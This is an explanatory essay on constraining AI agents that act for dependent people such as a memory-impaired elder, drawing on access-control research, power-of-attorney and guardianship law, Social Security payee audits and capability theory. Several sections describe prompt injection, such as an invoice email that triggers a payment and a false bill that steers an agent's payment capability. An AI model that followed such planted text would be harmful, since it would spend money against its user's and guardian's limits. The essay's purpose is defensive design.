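# Setting limits on AI agents that act for dependent or vulnerable people

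## Who sets limits on an agent, for whom, and against what

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, such as sending email or paying a bill, as well as answering questions. By late 2026, consumers can subscribe to one. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They also keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that detects a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves.

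Most tools for controlling such agents are designed for one person who both uses the agent and decides what it may do. But someone other than the user sets the limits when parents supervise a child's account, when a relative or court-appointed guardian manages an adult's money, or when a company supplies an agent to an employee. These limits have to hold against more people than usual, including the user and sometimes the person who set them.

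### The parties

In an invented case, Rosa is 79, has early memory loss and lives alone. An agent pays her bills and orders her groceries. Her daughter Ana holds a power of attorney, a document in which Rosa authorised her to act in financial matters, and Ana has set the agent's limits. It may pay four companies (electricity, water, phone and insurance) up to $200 a month each and spend up to $120 a week at one supermarket, for delivery to Rosa's address.

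Rosa is the dependent user, the person the agent acts for and whose authority someone else may limit. Ana is the guardian, a term used broadly here for anyone entitled to set such limits, whether a parent, a court appointee or the holder of a power of attorney. The other parties are the agent, its provider (the company that runs the model and builds the settings page where Ana typed her figures), and the service that receives the action, which for Rosa is her bank or the supermarket.

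A 15-year-old with a supervised account is in much the same position with a parent, though not with every product. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers Dots on its Plus plan only to subscribers aged 18 and over. The case of an employee with a company agent differs in one respect, which is that the agent spends the company's money under the company's authority. The employer is therefore limiting the use of something of its own, whereas Ana is limiting the use of something that belongs to Rosa.

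Writers on security use the word principal for a person or organisation whose authority an agent exercises. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the parties to an agent's action in five layers. The human user is at the top, as the source of legitimate authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the service that carries out the action. No layer should have more authority than the one above it. Rosa's case is hard to fit into this scheme because she and Ana both belong in the top layer, and the scheme has no rule for which of them prevails. The money is Rosa's and the agent works on her requests, but Ana can refuse a payment that Rosa wants, and for the limits to work, Rosa must not be able to override that refusal by telling the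 agent to go ahead.

In ordinary delegation, one person gives the agent part of her authority, sets the conditions, confirms sensitive steps and bears any loss. Consumer products follow this pattern. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature go through with the user's approval, and that users can watch, stop or redirect their Dots. Such approval protects users against the agent's mistakes, but it does little for Rosa on a bad day, because the person approving the purchase is the one whose judgment has slipped. Sending the approval requests to Ana fixes this, but she then learns what her mother buys and can refuse any of it.

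A diagnosis does not permanently settle the matter in Ana's favour either. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, point out that in England and Wales mental capacity is specific to a particular decision and may fluctuate. Rosa may be able to choose her groceries but unable to weigh an investment offer. Limits that suit her would cover only some matters, and somebody would need to revisit them.

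The people concerned disagree about who should control the agent. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of possible agents to 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. The healthy participants wanted to control the agent themselves. Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for the outcome. Participants with memory problems mostly wanted an agent that would speak up for them as they became less able to do so, and one suggested writing this into her legal papers. The study cannot show how common each view is, because the sample of 34 was small and drawn mostly from senior centres in lower-income areas, and participants were reacting to drawings of agents they had never used. But a product with a single "owner" setting gives control to one person,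 even though members of the same family may want different things.

### Permission and authority

A permission is a single operation that a system's rules allow, such as "pay the water company from the everyday account". Authority is everything a party can bring about with its permissions, directly or through others. An agent's authority can extend beyond what its permissions list, even when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose Rosa's bank tops up her everyday account from her savings whenever a payment would overdraw it. The agent has no permission to touch the savings, but it has authority over them because paying enough bills will draw them down, and Ana could miss this even if she read the list of permissions carefully.

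The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on programming languages. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces it to informal definitions in the computer scientist Mark Miller's thesis and proposes formal ones, with separate bounds for current and eventual authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies the distinction to AI agents and adds that the availability of a tool is separate from the authorisation to use it. For example, the software of Rosa's agent may well include a function for adding a new payee, but the rules determine whether the agent may call it.

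The scope of a grant of authority is its stated limits on actions, amounts, recipients, places and times. Ana's four companies and two spending figures are a scope. Writing one is harder than it looks because a busy person can easily confuse "up to $120 a week" with "up to $120 an order," which allow very different totals.

The standard rule for how wide an agent's scope should be is the principle of least privilege, which goes back to the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. As quoted in *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005), it requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit damage from accident or error, and secondarily from misuse. Least authority applies the same rule to everything a party can bring about, so it would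 cover Rosa's savings. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, judge a system both by how well it distributes the access that cooperation needs and by how well it withholds the rest. An agent that cannot pay the electricity company is safe in one respect, but it leaves Rosa without power.

What the job "needs" depends on how the agent does it. An agent could find out how much Rosa owes for her phone by opening the phone company's billing page or by searching her whole mailbox. If it proposes only the mailbox search, access to all her email looks indispensable, and every permission on the list will pass a test of necessity. Zhou and Zhang therefore want plans to be compared before permissions are tested. If A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires and G is the set already granted, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning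 that the grant covers everything the plan requires. It should ask for more only if no such plan exists. In Rosa's case, it would have to ask Ana.

Ambient authority is authority a program has because of the account it runs in, without anyone having granted it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a blog summary of the 2003 paper of that title by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, gives the Unix file system as an example. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks the account's permissions rather than a credential for that particular file. Agents that sign in as their users work in the same way. Ortiz notes that Dots can log in to websites with a saved password. If Rosa's agent logs in to her bank this way, it can do whatever her login permits, very likely including adding new payees and making much larger transfers, neither of which Ana granted. The alternative is to give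 the agent a capability, an unforgeable reference that names one resource and permits its use, instead of access to the whole account.

### Where a limit can sit

The easiest place to set a limit is in the instructions to the model. Ana writes "never spend more than $120 a week on groceries" and the model reads it along with the rest of its input. This often works, and it can express limits that no other mechanism can, such as "don't order ice cream if there is still some in the freezer". But Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforcement point, a place where something checks an attempted action and can stop it. They grant that training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. They object that this compliance is probabilistic, that nobody can verify it against every possible hostile input, and that it leaves no record of a decision that Ana could inspect afterwards.

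A separate program that checks each action before the agent can take it is a true enforcement point. If the model proposes a payment, the program compares the recipient and amount with Ana's rules before the payment goes through. Meta's Muse agent has a checker that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Medda and Gong's dementia-care design also separates the two roles. A language model plans, a fixed set of rules determines which actions are allowed, and nothing the planner writes can directly alter the patient's consent, the list of authorised contacts or the care plan. In a test on 18 scripted episodes, including withdrawn consent and untrusted text, the system met the requirements of all 18 without making a tool call that broke policy. A simple rule that reacts to events met the requirements of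 two episodes, and a planner without memory met those of one. The episodes came from the same requirements as the design and involved no patients, so the result shows that the rules work as their designers wrote them. The test did not cover whether families would write good rules.

The service that receives an agent's request can also refuse it. Rosa's bank, for example, might reject any payment to a new recipient. This limit has an advantage over any checker on the agent because it also applies when Rosa or a different agent makes the payment. Some services refuse to deal with agents at all. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

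Surapani and colleagues distinguish six possible positions for a check and find the same trade-off across them. Checks near the model have detailed information about the task but little power to stop it, while checks near the resource have strong power but little information about what the action is for. The bank can hold a $3,000 transfer, but it can't tell whether a $90 payment is for Rosa's weekly shop or for a second delivery of the same shop. Surapani and colleagues recommend layers, which seems right, though each additional layer gives somebody like Ana more to understand or take on trust.

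Limits also get lost between layers. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and will deliver to anybody. For Rosa, the equivalent would be a rule about four companies that reaches the bank as "may make payments", so that Ana's limit is lost even though every component works as designed. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that every effect the controls allow fall within what the approved policy allows. Meeting that condition requires accurate descriptions of what each service does.

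### How a limit can fail

The agent may exceed the limit even when no one is hostile. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that passes the task to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Both obey, and together they buy two. A timeout can have the same effect. If the supermarket's site stops responding, the first order may still have gone through, and if the agent tries again with a slightly different basket, the shop can't easily recognise the repeat. A limit on single actions, however strictly enforced, therefore does not limit the week's total. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each purchase reserves part of the allowance before it happens.

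The user may get around the limit. Rosa can open the bank's app herself or telephone the bank. One of the storyboards that Chang and colleagues used shows an older woman giving her niece unusually large sums. If Rosa's agent stopped her from doing the same, she could send the money another way. That isn't a failure if she understands what she is giving and wants to give it, because then the limit was wrong and avoiding it corrected the mistake. People also avoid limits set by parents and employers, but in those cases there is less doubt about who is entitled to object.

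An outsider may manipulate the agent, usually through prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow the outsider's instructions. Surapani and colleagues trace an example through their layers. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a helper that handles finance, but not the restriction that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, with no means of detecting that the request originated in a stranger's email. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks a program with legitimate authority into using that authority on their behalf.

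The outsider may also manipulate Rosa directly. If a caller persuades her that she owes a fine, she will tell the agent to pay it, and the caller needs no planted text. Defences that trace the source of an instruction don't help here, because the instruction comes from the agent's proper user. A fixed list of recipients still stops the payment, at least through the agent.

Finally, the guardian may abuse the limit. Surapani and colleagues list careless or malicious users, outside attackers, compromised helper agents, dishonest tool makers and insiders who hand out overly broad credentials. Their list has no separate entry for someone who is entitled to set the rules and sets them for her own benefit. Ana could add herself as a fifth payee, or have the agent report every message her mother sends. A checker would enforce these settings just as it would enforce honest ones, and the harder it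 is for Rosa to override, the more control Ana has over her. One participant told Chang and colleagues about a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without her input. The friend did not want to find a new lawyer because she feared her son would stop loving her. Medda and Gong's design lets patients and carers report a concern, which opens a case for review but cannot itself change any permission. Such a channel would help Rosa only if someone other than Ana reads the reports.

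## Legal records: how authority over another person's affairs is divided and supervised

Ana can limit her mother's agent because her mother, Rosa, signed a document that lets Ana act for her. The law on such documents determines how much of Rosa's business Ana may conduct, and so how much of it she could hand to software. Lawyers have worked on how to limit this kind of authority for far longer than programmers have, and courts and auditors have recorded some of the ways their solutions fail.

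### Powers of attorney

Several US states base their rules on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) that states can adopt with their own changes. The Act's term for someone in Ana's position is "agent", which could be confused with software, so "holder" is safer.

Under the Act, Rosa can give general authority by naming subjects such as banking, taxes or real property, or by allowing Ana to do everything Rosa could do herself. Even that broader grant excludes a short list of acts, which Ana may perform only if the document expressly mentions them. Utah Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) has nearly the same list. The Act's drafters required express mention because these acts could use up Rosa's property or upset her plans for who inherits it.

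| What Ana might want done | Authority she needs under the Act |
|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | General authority |
| Read the emails in which bills arrive | General authority, though Maine requires an express grant |
| Hire an accountant | General authority |
| Send Rosa's grandson birthday money | Express grant to make gifts, with a default cap per recipient |
| Change the beneficiary of Rosa's life insurance | Express grant to change beneficiaries |
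| Let her brother act for her while she travels | Express grant to delegate |

The entry for Maine relies on the text on FindLaw, which includes authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications among the powers that must be expressly granted. This matters for AI agents because many of them start by reading the principal's email.

Whether a payment is legally a gift or a bill depends on its purpose. A $50 transfer to the grandson might be a present or his pay for mowing the lawn, and checking only the recipient and the amount can't distinguish the two. Ana's fixed list of four companies avoids this problem, but it also blocks his pay along with any gifts.

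It is unclear whether Ana may use an AI agent at all, and the Act's drafters, working in 2006, did not address the question. The Act requires a holder to be a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another legal entity, which excludes software. One reading is that the AI agent is Ana's tool, like a bank's automatic payment service, and its actions count as her own. Another is that she has delegated to the company that runs it. She would then need an express grant to delegate, but she would not be liable for the company's errors if she had chosen and monitored it with care. The first reading fits well if the software pays four regular bills, but less well if it decides which of Rosa's investments to sell.

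Ana has some duties that the document cannot remove. She must follow Rosa's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in Rosa's best interest. She must also act in good faith and within the authority granted to her. Unless the document provides otherwise, she must keep a record of every transaction. Many people, including Rosa's other relatives and her caregiver, can ask a court to review Ana's actions.

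Other defaults are looser than a security engineer would choose. If two grants overlap, the broader one controls. Two holders may each act alone, and NCCUSL's commentary warns that they may compete for control of an incapacitated person and her property. An extra rule stops holders from using the power to give themselves an interest in the principal's property, but it exempts spouses, ancestors and descendants, including Ana. If the document allows gifts, only her general duties and the cap on gifts limit what she can give herself.

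The power of attorney also leaves Rosa's own rights intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) quotes the Social Security Administration as saying that such a document "does not lessen the rights of the individual". While Rosa has capacity, she can revoke Ana's authority or buy what she likes. A setting that lets Ana veto Rosa's purchases therefore depends on Rosa's consent. If Rosa withdraws that consent and Ana believes Rosa can no longer judge for herself, Ana's remedy is to go to court.

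### Limited guardianship

A court can appoint someone to make decisions for an adult who cannot make them. Many states call this person a guardian for personal matters and a conservator for money. Kohn and English (2022), in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, define a limited guardianship as one that gives the guardian only some of the powers that state law allows. They trace it to the doctrine of the "least restrictive alternative", which American courts first applied in the 1960s to people confined for mental health treatment. Idaho passed what appears to be the first limited guardianship statute in 1976, and by 1987 more than forty states had one.

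The current model law is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017. English chaired the committee that drafted it and Kohn was its reporter, so they write as its advocates. Under the act, a court may not appoint a guardian if a less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs, and may not order a full guardianship if a limited one would. Even if a judge knows that Rosa's memory will get worse, the judge may grant a guardian only the powers she needs someone to hold now. No court may take away her right to challenge the guardianship or to seek a lawyer to do so.

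The version in force in Washington State, *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), requires clear and convincing evidence, and neither age nor a diagnosis is enough alone. The court must find that the person cannot meet essential needs even with supportive services, "technological assistance" or help in making decisions. The 2006 power-of-attorney act has a similar phrase in its definition of incapacity. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent that reliably pays Rosa's bills is assistance of this kind, and that with it she is not incapacitated, though a judge would not have to accept this. If the judge did, a well-limited agent might keep her out of guardianship.

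Practice has lagged far behind the statutes. Kohn and English cite a survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties, published in 2014, in which limited guardianships made up 1% of adult guardianship cases and limited conservatorships 2% of adult conservatorship cases. In the District of Columbia, at least 84% of the guardianships that courts granted to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities from 2015 through 2017 were full and permanent. Paperwork partly explains this, because in most states a petitioner can ask for full powers all at once but must list each power when asking for limited ones. The 2017 act instead requires anyone who asks for full powers to explain why limited ones would not do. The Iowa and D.C. figures come from courts working under older laws, most of which stated a preference for limited orders but did not change the forms. They are good evidence that a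 stated preference achieves little. If an app offers "allow everything" as one button and a narrow grant as a page of fields, busy relatives will probably choose full access most of the time too.

A court can also issue a specific order instead of appointing anyone. The Kansas Judicial Council gives the examples of an order authorising a single nursing home admission or house sale. Under a Washington State Legislature provision, a court can bar a particular person from access to someone they put at serious risk. The first kind of order resembles a single-use permission, and the second resembles a blocked contact. According to Kohn and English, lawyers seem to use single-transaction orders mostly for lawsuit settlements, trusts and public benefits planning, so there is little experience of them in everyday affairs like Rosa's.

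### Supported decision-making and the dispute over substitutes

In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision herself and chooses people to help her understand the options and communicate her choice. The Uniform Law Commission's *Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017) promotes this as an alternative to guardianship. The strongest legal basis for supported decision-making is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it.

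The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states must abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, and replace it with support. Supporters of this position argue that tests of mental capacity single out disabled people, since other adults can make foolish purchases without being tested. They also argue that courts and families rarely try support properly while guardianship is available. The Iowa survey is some evidence for the second argument, because intellectual disability accounted for 62% of appointments there, and Kohn and English note that people with such disabilities can generally make at least some decisions with help.

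Critics reply that somebody has to decide for a person in a coma or with very advanced dementia. The committee answers that when real efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her "best interests". The critics consider this still a substitute decision, with fewer safeguards if no court has appointed the person making it. Canada and Australia both declared when they ratified the convention that they read it as permitting substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

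The two positions lead to different agent designs. If Rosa tells a supportive agent to pay a stranger $3,000, it explains what is unusual about the payment, suggests that she call Ana, perhaps waits a day, and then pays. Under the substitute design, the agent sends the decision to Ana, who can refuse. The supportive design respects Rosa's wishes when she wants to help a niece, but it doesn't protect her when a fraudster has coached her to insist. The committee's position seems hard to defend in the fraud case unless support includes the power to delay, and a long enough delay has nearly the same effect as a refusal.

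### Representative payees

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the largest system of limited authority with a detailed audit record. When the SSA finds that someone cannot manage their benefits, it appoints a representative payee to receive and spend the money for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025) reports that about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million beneficiaries in fiscal year 2024. Just over half of those beneficiaries were children.

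Ana's power of attorney would not make her a representative payee. The US Treasury does not recognise general powers of attorney for recurring benefit payments, partly because they are easier to abuse. A payee's authority is also narrower than Ana's. A payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, save the rest, keep records and report changes that affect eligibility. The Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Representative Payee Program* (2025) says that a payee cannot enter into binding contracts for the beneficiary. A payee would therefore exceed her authority if her AI agent signed Rosa up for a two-year phone plan, even at a good price.

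The Social Security Administration screens people who apply to be payees for serious convictions and past misuse of benefits. Much of this screening uses their Social Security numbers, but BenefitsLink (2017) quotes an inspector general's estimate that 22,426 beneficiaries had an individual payee without one. After appointment, some payees must account for the money every year, but spouses and custodial parents are among those exempt. Family members serve more than 85% of beneficiaries with payees, and most payees are not required to have training. The exemption saves honest relatives paperwork, but it also removes a routine check on a group that includes people with easy access to the money.

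When somebody complains, SSA is supposed to investigate immediately. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023) randomly sampled 100 of the 14,877 allegations still pending from a three-year period. Staff had not properly investigated 81 of them, or had not documented their work. For 45 of those 81, the auditors found no sign that staff had taken even the first steps, such as contacting the beneficiary and the payee. They estimated that staff had failed to properly investigate or document about 12,050 of the pending allegations, and that SSA had continued to pay roughly $186 million to the payees concerned. That is the amount at risk, because nobody had established how much of it the payees misused.

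The auditors blamed poor training and missing reminders. The case system sent an alert only when staff opened a case, so an allegation could stay pending indefinitely. One SSA region asked for regular lists of cases more than a year old. From 2011 through 2022, it accumulated four undecided allegations, while the other nine regions averaged 5,425. Regions differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the lists probably account for part of it. SSA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, but in June 2026 its Office of the Inspector General still listed three as open, including the one to work through the backlog.

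Revocation also failed. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* reports an inspector general's estimate that SSA paid about $367 million, on behalf of about 13,500 beneficiaries, to payees it had terminated or never selected. SSA kept its decisions about payees in one database and the payment details in another, and staff did not always update the second. Ana's family could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If her brother replaces her and the agent's provider changes the name on the settings page, the change has no effect at the bank until the bank stops accepting the old credential.

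### Children and parental consent

In most US states, someone under 18 can cancel a contract, and can still do so for a reasonable time after turning 18, while an adult on the other side remains bound. The main exception is contracts for necessities such as food and shelter. Under California's Family Code, a minor also cannot delegate power, which makes it doubtful whether a 15-year-old there can appoint a person or an AI agent to contract for her. These rules don't stop an agent from placing an order, but they give the family an argument for a refund, which parents have used in disputes over in-app purchases.

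Parental-consent law concerns data more than actions. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires an online service to obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at such children or knows it is dealing with one. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission tightened the rules and took the position that disclosing a child's data to others to train AI needs separate consent. A parent who consents under COPPA agrees to the collection and use of data, but does not set a spending limit for an agent or choose whom it may write to. The act does not cover children aged 13 or older.

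Newer state laws cover older children by regulating app stores. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. These laws require stores to determine each account holder's age group, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for downloads and purchases. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and the state appealed. California chose a lighter scheme that starts on 1 January 2027. The operating system will ask for an age when someone sets up a device and pass an age bracket to apps. Injunctions, appeals and amendments change which rules apply every few months, so companies have to keep checking each state's law.

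Under the app-store laws, a parent consents to an app or a purchase. That suits a game, which does much the same thing each day. But an agent that a parent approves for homework in September may be able to send email and book tickets by December, and the original consent to the download doesn't cover those new abilities. A parent who wants to limit them depends on the product's own settings.

### When an outsider does not know the limit

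An employer may bear a loss even when it has set its agent a clear limit. Suppose a company authorises its purchasing agent to order up to $500 of supplies at a time. After a year of buying from the same dealer, the agent orders $4,000 worth. The order exceeds the agent's actual authority. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider believes the agent is authorised to perform. If the dealer had never heard of the limit and the order looked normal, the company may have to pay.

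The doctrine exists so that people can trade without investigating everyone they deal with. The 2006 act contains a similar rule for powers of attorney. A bank that accepts a notarised document in good faith may rely on it unless the bank actually knows that the holder is exceeding her authority, and in a large bank only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts. The drafters deliberately placed this risk on Rosa, because a power of attorney is useless to her if banks refuse it. In a survey of lawyers before the drafting, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting powers of attorney accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty. Under the act, a bank that refuses without a valid reason may face a court order and legal fees. A bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the holder lacks authority, or if it reports suspected abuse to adult protective services. So a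 private instruction to Ana, or to her software, protects Rosa much less than one the bank has seen. South and colleagues would put the limits into a credential that a dealer or bank can check, which would make it harder for either to claim it didn't know about them.

How these doctrines apply to AI remains unsettled. South and colleagues note that traditional ideas of intent and consent are hard to apply to autonomous systems. They cite a case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for what its website chatbot told a customer, and lost. The decision supports holding a company to its own chatbot's statements, but it is weaker authority for a case like Rosa's, in which a consumer's agent deals with a company under limits set by a third person.

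Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form contracts even if no human reviewed the deal. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's automated system may be able to avoid the result if the system gave her no chance to correct it. This provision covers human error, so it does not obviously help Rosa if her own agent orders the groceries twice. She would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or bring a claim against the agent's provider.

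### What the records leave out

These sources establish what a holder, guardian or payee may do, and the audits show how supervision failed in cases that reached an office. Both are much poorer evidence of how often people abuse these powers. SSA staff recorded an average of 11,329 allegations of misuse a year, or about 1.5 for every 1,000 beneficiaries who had payees in 2024. That could mean that misuse is rare or, equally, that small children and people with dementia seldom report it. The guardianship data are worse. Kohn and English quote a 2018 Senate committee report which found that few states could count the people under guardianship, let alone record their guardians' powers.

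Private arrangements like Ana's leave the fewest records. The National Center for State Courts' *Alternatives to Guardianships and Conservatorships* warns that abuse in these arrangements often goes unnoticed for long periods because no judge oversees them. An AI agent that logged every payment would give investigators better evidence than loose receipts. But under the 2006 act, Ana has to hand over her records without a court order only if the request comes from Rosa, another fiduciary acting for Rosa (such as a conservator), a protective agency or, after Rosa's death, the representative of her estate. The drafters kept this list short to protect the financial privacy of people like Rosa. If Rosa's son suspected his sister, he would have to petition a court to see the log.

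## Theory: what capability systems can enforce, and what no monitor can

Courts and auditors mostly deal with misused authority after the money is gone. Since the 1960s, some computer scientists have tried to prevent misuse with capabilities, which are unforgeable references to particular resources. They have proved a good deal about what such systems can prevent, but related proofs show that no program can enforce some of the limits Ana would most like to set.

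### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

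Rosa's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it keeps a record of the week's grocery spending among Rosa's files, and also stores documents for people who work on her house. A plumber's software sends an invoice and asks the agent to save it under a name that happens to match the spending record's. The plumber can't write to Rosa's files, but the agent can, and it overwrites the record. The agent then counts the week's spending from zero, so it could exceed Ana's $120 limit even though nobody changed the limit.

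Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in the system directory, but some customers had good reasons to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but then somebody would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

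Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. She can only give references she holds, and she has none to the billing file. Likewise, the plumber's software would need a reference to Rosa's spending record to have the agent write to it.

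Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The first, cp, receives two file names, so it has to run with access to every file the user might name. With the second, cat, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. An agent that logs in with Rosa's password resembles cp, and one that holds only a capability to pay the electricity company resembles cat.

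Capabilities don't remove the problem entirely. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks, then proved that capabilities can't guarantee it. Capabilities stop an attacker who has to name the target, but not one who influences which of its own references the deputy uses. Suppose someone emails Rosa's agent that a $190 electricity bill is due today. The email contains no capability, but if the agent believes it, the sender has in effect chosen which capability the agent uses and for how much. Rajani and colleagues also found restrictions on programs under which capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack, but they say these restrictions make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

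This gap leaves AI agents open to prompt injection, because what an agent reads is supposed to affect what it does. Capabilities limit what an injected instruction can make the agent do. If the agent can pay only four companies, the false email cannot make it send money to a stranger, though it can cause an early or duplicate payment. Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking, in which the system records where each value came from and blocks changes that an untrusted party has influenced. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, takes a similar approach.

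### How a program comes to hold a capability

A capability system's guarantees depend on its rules for acquiring references. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) models programs, files and accounts as objects, and one object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. An object can get a reference in four ways. Suppose Rosa's agent starts a shopping helper, and a payment object can pay the supermarket. First, whoever set up the system may have given the helper a reference to the payment object from the beginning. Second, if the helper creates an object itself, it holds the only reference to that object. Third, if the agent already holds the payment reference, it can build that reference into the helper when it creates the helper. Fourth, the agent can send the payment reference to an existing helper in a message, but only if it holds references to both the helper and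 the payment object.

Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links the helper to Rosa's savings, no series of messages can create one. But this protection depends on which references exist at the start. If the provider starts every agent with a reference to the user's whole mailbox, careful delegation later won't take that reference away.

The platform also has to rule out every other way to reach an object. Miller excludes C++ because a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference, and standard Java because objects can interact through shared variables without holding references to each other. So a developer's claim that an agent uses capabilities holds only if the underlying software blocks these routes.

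### Weakening and withdrawing a capability

A capability in this model gives full and permanent access to the object it names. Passing on a weaker version, called attenuation, therefore requires an intermediate object. If the helper only needs to know how much Rosa owes for electricity, the agent can create an object that reports the balance but ignores payment requests. The agent then gives the helper a reference to that object, not to the payment object. Anyone who holds a capability can create such a filter without asking an administrator to change the system's rules.

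Revocation works in a similar way, through a pattern that the computer scientist David Redell described in 1974:

1. The agent creates a forwarder and a switch that controls it.
2. It gives the helper a reference to the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. The helper sends its payment requests to the forwarder, which passes them to the payment object as long as the switch is on.
4. To withdraw access, the agent turns the switch off. The helper still has its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes anything on.

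If the helper has shared the forwarder with other programs, they lose access at the same moment. *Capability Myths Demolished* attributes the widespread belief that nobody can revoke a capability to confusion about this pattern. The belief is literally true, since the helper keeps its reference, but that reference no longer gives it any access.

The pattern makes supervision harder. Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a sensitive object, but the list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder. Ana needs to know who can cause a payment, directly or indirectly. A settings page that showed only direct permissions would have the same fault as the officer's list, and it would show her less the more carefully the agent delegated.

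The forwarder also works only if the object behind it doesn't give the helper a way to bypass it. Suppose the helper asks for a bank statement and the bank's software includes a direct reference to the account in its reply. The helper can then use the account without going through the forwarder, so the switch no longer stops it. A membrane prevents this by putting a forwarder around every reference that crosses in either direction, with one switch for all of them. It lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can make the recipient forget a number. Turning off the membrane therefore stops future payments, but it doesn't reverse old ones or take back what the helper has read.

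### Macaroons

Forwarders suit programs that run on one trusted platform, but Rosa's bank, her supermarket and the agent's provider run separate systems. It therefore helps if the credential itself contains the limits. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed such a credential in *Macaroons*. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature.

The signature uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the string for a new message, and the string does not reveal the key. If K is the bank's secret key for one grant and c₁, c₂ and so on are the caveats, then the signatures are:

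s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, cᵢ₊₁)

Each signature serves as the key for the next. The macaroon contains only the last one.

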